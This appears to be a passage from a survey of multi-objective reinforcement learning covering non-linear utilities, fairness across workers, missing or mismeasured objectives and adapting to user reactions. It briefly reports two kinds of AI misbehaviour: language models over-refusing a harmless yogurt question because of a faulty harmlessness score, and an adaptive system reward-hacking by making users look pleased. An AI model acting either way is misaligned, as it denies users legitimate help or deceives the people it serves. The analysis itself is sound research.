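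Some problems involve several timescales. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) simulate three workers who share three toxic tasks for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity (70, 25 or 10) multiplied by one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus noise. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. If the most skilled worker always takes the most toxic task and the least skilled takes the least toxic, their average daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, from most to least skilled. All three are below the daily threshold, but the most skilled worker accumulates 525 in a month.

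An agent trained on daily harm chose this fixed schedule. An agent trained on each month's harm rotated the workers to keep everyone near 400, which pushed some days above 25. Applying the utility to average monthly doses protected the two more skilled workers but left the third worse off, as did combining all three timescales. Some of these differences may come from the algorithms, since Mertens and colleagues used a different one for each criterion. They also used only three random seeds.

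They conclude that the problem is too hard for everyone to be safe, and the arithmetic supports this. Dividing each worker's dose by one minus their skill gives the toxicity of their task, and these toxicities must add up to 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If all three workers received monthly doses of 400, the total would be only 3,100.

### Do linear weights miss part of the front?

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023), the paper that introduced CAPQL, considers problems with finitely many states and actions, no fixed end and discounted rewards. It proves that if policies may choose actions at random, the achievable average returns form a convex set, and every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some weighting. This seems to contradict a common criticism of linear methods, repeated in *gTLO* (2022), that they can't find policies in non-convex regions of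 the front.

The two claims concern different sets of policies. If the robot can only follow A, B, C or D, then C is on the Pareto front but no weighting selects it. If the robot can also randomise between policies, some mixtures of B and D beat C, so C is no longer on the front.

However, maximising a weighted sum may not select a particular policy, even if that policy is optimal for the weighting, because other policies can tie with it. At p = 4/11, B, D and all their mixtures are tied, but a tiny error in p makes only B or only D optimal. Lu, Herman and Yu add that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which excludes nearly all of the front in their setting. CAPQL's concave term is meant to solve both problems.

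The theorem also covers only average returns, so it doesn't help a user who needs both minimums on every run. Tossing the coin once before each run never satisfies this user. If the robot could change gait during a run without a penalty, it could toss the coin at every step instead, and most long runs would end close to (4, 8.29).

### Selecting policies without linear weights

A threshold rule can select C directly by choosing the fastest policy among those that save at least 7 units of energy. *gTLO* builds a multi-policy method on this kind of rule. A return-conditioned policy, as in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, lets the user ask for a return of (4, 7). But if results vary from run to run, a policy that averages (4, 7) could still miss one of the minimums in many runs.

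Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted Chebyshev utility, which judges a policy by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal return **z**:

minimise over π: max over i of wᵢ (zᵢ − Vᵢ(π)).

With an ideal of (10, 10), C falls short by 6 on speed and 3 on energy. If the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, C's worst weighted shortfall is 2, compared with 2.67 for B, 3 for D and 6 for A. C is therefore the best choice if the robot can't mix policies, but D would score highest under a linear utility with the same weights. The method searches for Pareto-stationary policies, meaning that no small change improves every objective at once, though a much better policy may still exist further away.

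A minimum for the whole run also makes the best action depend on what the robot has already collected. Suppose it has one stretch left, in which it can add 2 units of either speed or energy saved. If it has (2, 7), it should add speed, and if it has (3, 5), it should save energy. The robot may be in the same place both times, so a policy that takes only its position as input can't choose correctly in both cases. The usual learning rule also fails, because it treats future rewards separately from past ones. Mertens and colleagues note that successor features have a related limitation. A non-linear utility of each step can be included as an extra feature, but once the features are summed over time, only weighted sums of the totals are possible.

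*AETDICE* adds the time and the rewards collected so far to the state. It then replaces each reward with the change in utility that the step causes:

new reward = F(collected + **r**) − F(collected),

where F is the user's utility for a whole run. These changes add up to F of the total return, so ordinary single-reward methods work again, including those that learn from fixed datasets. The method can also apply a second, concave function to the average utilities, for people who care about both single runs and averages. The drawback is that the new rewards depend on F, so each new utility needs its own training. That is what the two-phase design was meant to avoid.

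### Preparing for many non-linear utilities

One way to keep the two phases is to train on a varied set of utilities in advance. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, compare policies by their whole distribution of returns instead of the average. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, apply the idea to language models. They create about ten utility functions that each rise with every objective. They label each training reply with the function under which it ranks highest relative to other replies, then fine-tune one model to write replies that match a given label.

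Cheng and colleagues tested the model on 100 random constraints on harmlessness and humour, and recorded how often the best available setting satisfied each one. The average was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for Rewarded Soups and 0.56 for Rewards-in-Context. This shows how often a suitable setting exists, but not whether a user would get it.

The user still chooses a setting by entering ordinary weights. The system converts them into target scores and picks the utility function that gives those targets the highest value. A user who needs a minimum score on one objective therefore can't state it directly, and ten functions allow at most ten settings. The system also compares the functions' raw values, so a function that tends to produce high numbers may be picked too often. Cheng and colleagues use percentile ranks to avoid this problem during training.

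*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) lets the user specify the utility after training. Standard forward-backward agents tend to learn deterministic policies. These are enough for any weighted sum of rewards, but a goal such as using two actions equally often requires randomness when there is only one state. The soft version therefore also rewards randomness during training. The length of the task vector **z** controls how random the policy is, from uniform at length 0 to nearly deterministic as the length approaches 1.

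Bagatella and colleagues prove that a family of policies, if trained exactly, contains one arbitrarily close to the best for any differentiable utility function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. To find such a policy, they draw 1,024 task vectors, predict the visits of the policy for each vector, and run the policy with the highest predicted utility. The table compares the two versions in a small two-dimensional environment, where the same additional model predicts visits for both.

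| Goal | Standard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitating a random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Exploring evenly | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Meeting a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robust performance | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The constraint result is the most relevant here and the least certain. It averages three random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.52. The non-linear tests on simulated robots covered exploration and imitation, but not constraints or trade-offs between objectives. The soft version usually did better in these tests. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that the full guarantee requires infinitely long task vectors.

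The method suits the utility of the average return, because average visits determine average returns. Requiring a minimum return in every run is harder, since average visits don't directly show which rewards came from the same run. The method would need to add running reward totals to the agent's state, as *AETDICE* does, and use a smooth approximation of the pass-or-fail utility.

### An objective nobody measured

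A user may also want something that the designer left out. Suppose the robot's policies A, B, C and D score 1, 2, 9 and 4 for quietness, and a user weights speed at 0.4, energy saved at 0.2 and quietness at 0.4. C scores 6.6 overall for this user and B only 5.2. If the robot measures just speed and energy, no weighting of those two will make it choose C.

This user and the one with minimums would both keep choosing C. An agent that infers weights might treat these choices as mistakes, but more of them wouldn't help it find a suitable weighting. It needs a different utility function for the user with minimums and a new objective for this one. Asking why they chose C would probably be more useful than asking for another comparison.

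Adding the objective later works only if someone can define and measure it. Reward-free methods, such as the one Chen and colleagues adapted, aim to handle any reward function given at test time, but someone still has to supply it. The policy family must also contain suitable behaviour. A robot that never tried a quiet gait may have no quiet policy to choose, even once it can measure noise.

An incorrectly measured objective causes a different problem. Suppose a faulty meter records that D saves 10 units of energy when it saves only 3. D's true return is (1, 3), which is worse than B's on both objectives, so no user should get D. The robot still chooses it for every user with p below 4/11. A user with p = 0.2 gets 2.6 instead of the 6.4 that B would give. Raising p makes the robot avoid D but doesn't correct the meter, and the error still affects the scores unless energy has a weight of zero.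 The language models that refused a harmless question about yogurt had the same kind of fault in their harmlessness score. An independent measurement can expose such a fault.

### A changed environment

Even a correct preference can lead to the wrong policy if the environment changes. On a wet floor, the robot's returns might fall to (3, 1) for A and (7, 5) for B. A user with p = 0.8 should now get B, which is worth 6.6, instead of A, which is worth 2.6. A network that has learned to run A for p = 0.8 will keep running it unless it can detect the wet floor and has learned how to respond.

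Teoh and colleagues built a benchmark to test agents across varied environments. They trained as many of eight multi-objective algorithms as each task allowed, randomly changing features such as friction or the layout of a maze after every episode. The table gives the best algorithm's interquartile mean score for each task. The score is normalised hypervolume, where 1 is ideal.

| Task | Best score |
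|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| Hopper | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | 0.41 |
| Maze with lava | 0.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

In one maze, a specialist took efficient routes, while an agent trained on many mazes wandered and crossed the goals by chance. These results show how hard it is to learn one family for many environments, but most of the tests stay within the range used in training. For a stricter test, Teoh and colleagues left one Super Mario stage out of training, and the agents scored close to zero on it. The researchers suggest that the agents had memorised stages instead of learning general skills. But the best overall score was 0.07, so the agents hadn't learned the other stages well either.

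In another experiment, Teoh and colleagues scored agents on the standard Hopper reward, which combines forward speed, control effort and staying upright. Several multi-objective agents outperformed an agent trained on that exact reward in all six test environments. On a normal floor, one of them leaned forward, but on a slippery floor it did best with more weight on torso height, which kept it upright. Because the weights that achieved the same goal changed with the floor, weights that express a person's values in one environment may need adjusting in another.

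The comparison favours the multi-objective agents, because Teoh and colleagues picked the best weights for each environment after seeing the scores. The single-objective agent got as many attempts but had learned only one behaviour. A user would need trial runs to find the right weights on a new floor, so adaptation would be few-shot.

### Switching policies when the user seems unhappy

Preferences can change after the system has chosen a policy, and users may not think to report the change. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that watches for signs of dissatisfaction. It starts with a default policy or one based on earlier interactions with the same person. After each run, it interprets the user's facial expression or tone of voice in context, and switches to another trained policy if the current one seems wrong.

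Harland and colleagues argue that no system can be certain of a new user's preferences before the first interaction, so some later correction is unavoidable. With a trained policy family, the system can make that correction by switching policies, without retraining. This is a good argument for being able to switch but a weaker one for reading faces, since the user could press a button marked "faster" instead. They expect reactions to take less effort than explicit feedback and to reduce response bias, but they present no experiments.

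The proposal depends on two assumptions: that the system can tell what the user disliked, and that it can then find a better policy. The first may be the harder one to satisfy. If the robot runs B and the user frowns, the user might want A for its speed or D for its energy saving, or might have had bad news. Harland and colleagues suggest the following update for each objective's weight:

change = α · reaction · (observed return − ideal return) − τ,

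where α sets the step size and τ is an activation threshold. Suppose the ideal speed is 10, B delivers 8, the reaction is −1 and α is 0.05. The first term raises the weight on speed by 0.1. But the system needs to know the user's ideal return, which may be as hard to find as their weights. Read literally, the formula also subtracts τ when the user doesn't react at all, so the weights would drift. The threshold is presumably meant to block small updates.

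Once the system has decided on a direction, it can jump to the best policy for the new weights or move to the next one along the front. Small steps may seem more stable to the user but take longer to reach a distant policy. Harland and colleagues admit that any correction is "one step behind". Someone who wants speed on the way out (p = 0.8) and economy on the way back (p = 0.2) could get the wrong policy every time, unless the system learns that the preference depends on which way they are travelling. The unwanted behaviour has also happened by the time a user reacts, so Harland and colleagues recommend explaining decisions and making amends for any harm.

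If a user remains unhappy with every policy, Harland and colleagues suggest that an objective may be missing. This warning would be useful, but the user could also have a non-linear utility, or the system could be misreading their face. In a first experiment, researchers could recruit people who have already chosen a policy, start them on a different one, and include some annoyances unrelated to the robot. They could then compare reading people's reactions with giving them a simple button, by counting how many unwanted runs each person sits through before getting the policy they chose.

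### Preferences the system should not simply follow

A system that adapts to reactions could learn to make the user look pleased without serving them well. Harland and colleagues warn of this kind of reward hacking and suggest that the system explain its updates so that people can check them.

The person who sets the preference may also not bear its consequences. In the toxicity example, an employer's utility adds up the harm to three workers. The harm curve flattens at high doses, so once a worker is well over the limit, a further dose barely changes the total. This gives the employer a reason to concentrate the exposure on one worker. A concave utility has the opposite effect because improvements count most for whoever is worst off. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) proposes learning a set of fair policies so that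 users with different preferences can choose among them.

Restricting the weights that users may enter is a poor safeguard. An operator who wants the robot to save at least 6 units of energy might require a weight of at least 0.2 on energy. A user with p = 0.8 would meet that rule and still get A, which saves only 1 unit. If the policies are stored as a set, the operator can delete A, but with a preference-conditioned network the operator would have to find and block every weighting that produces a policy like A.
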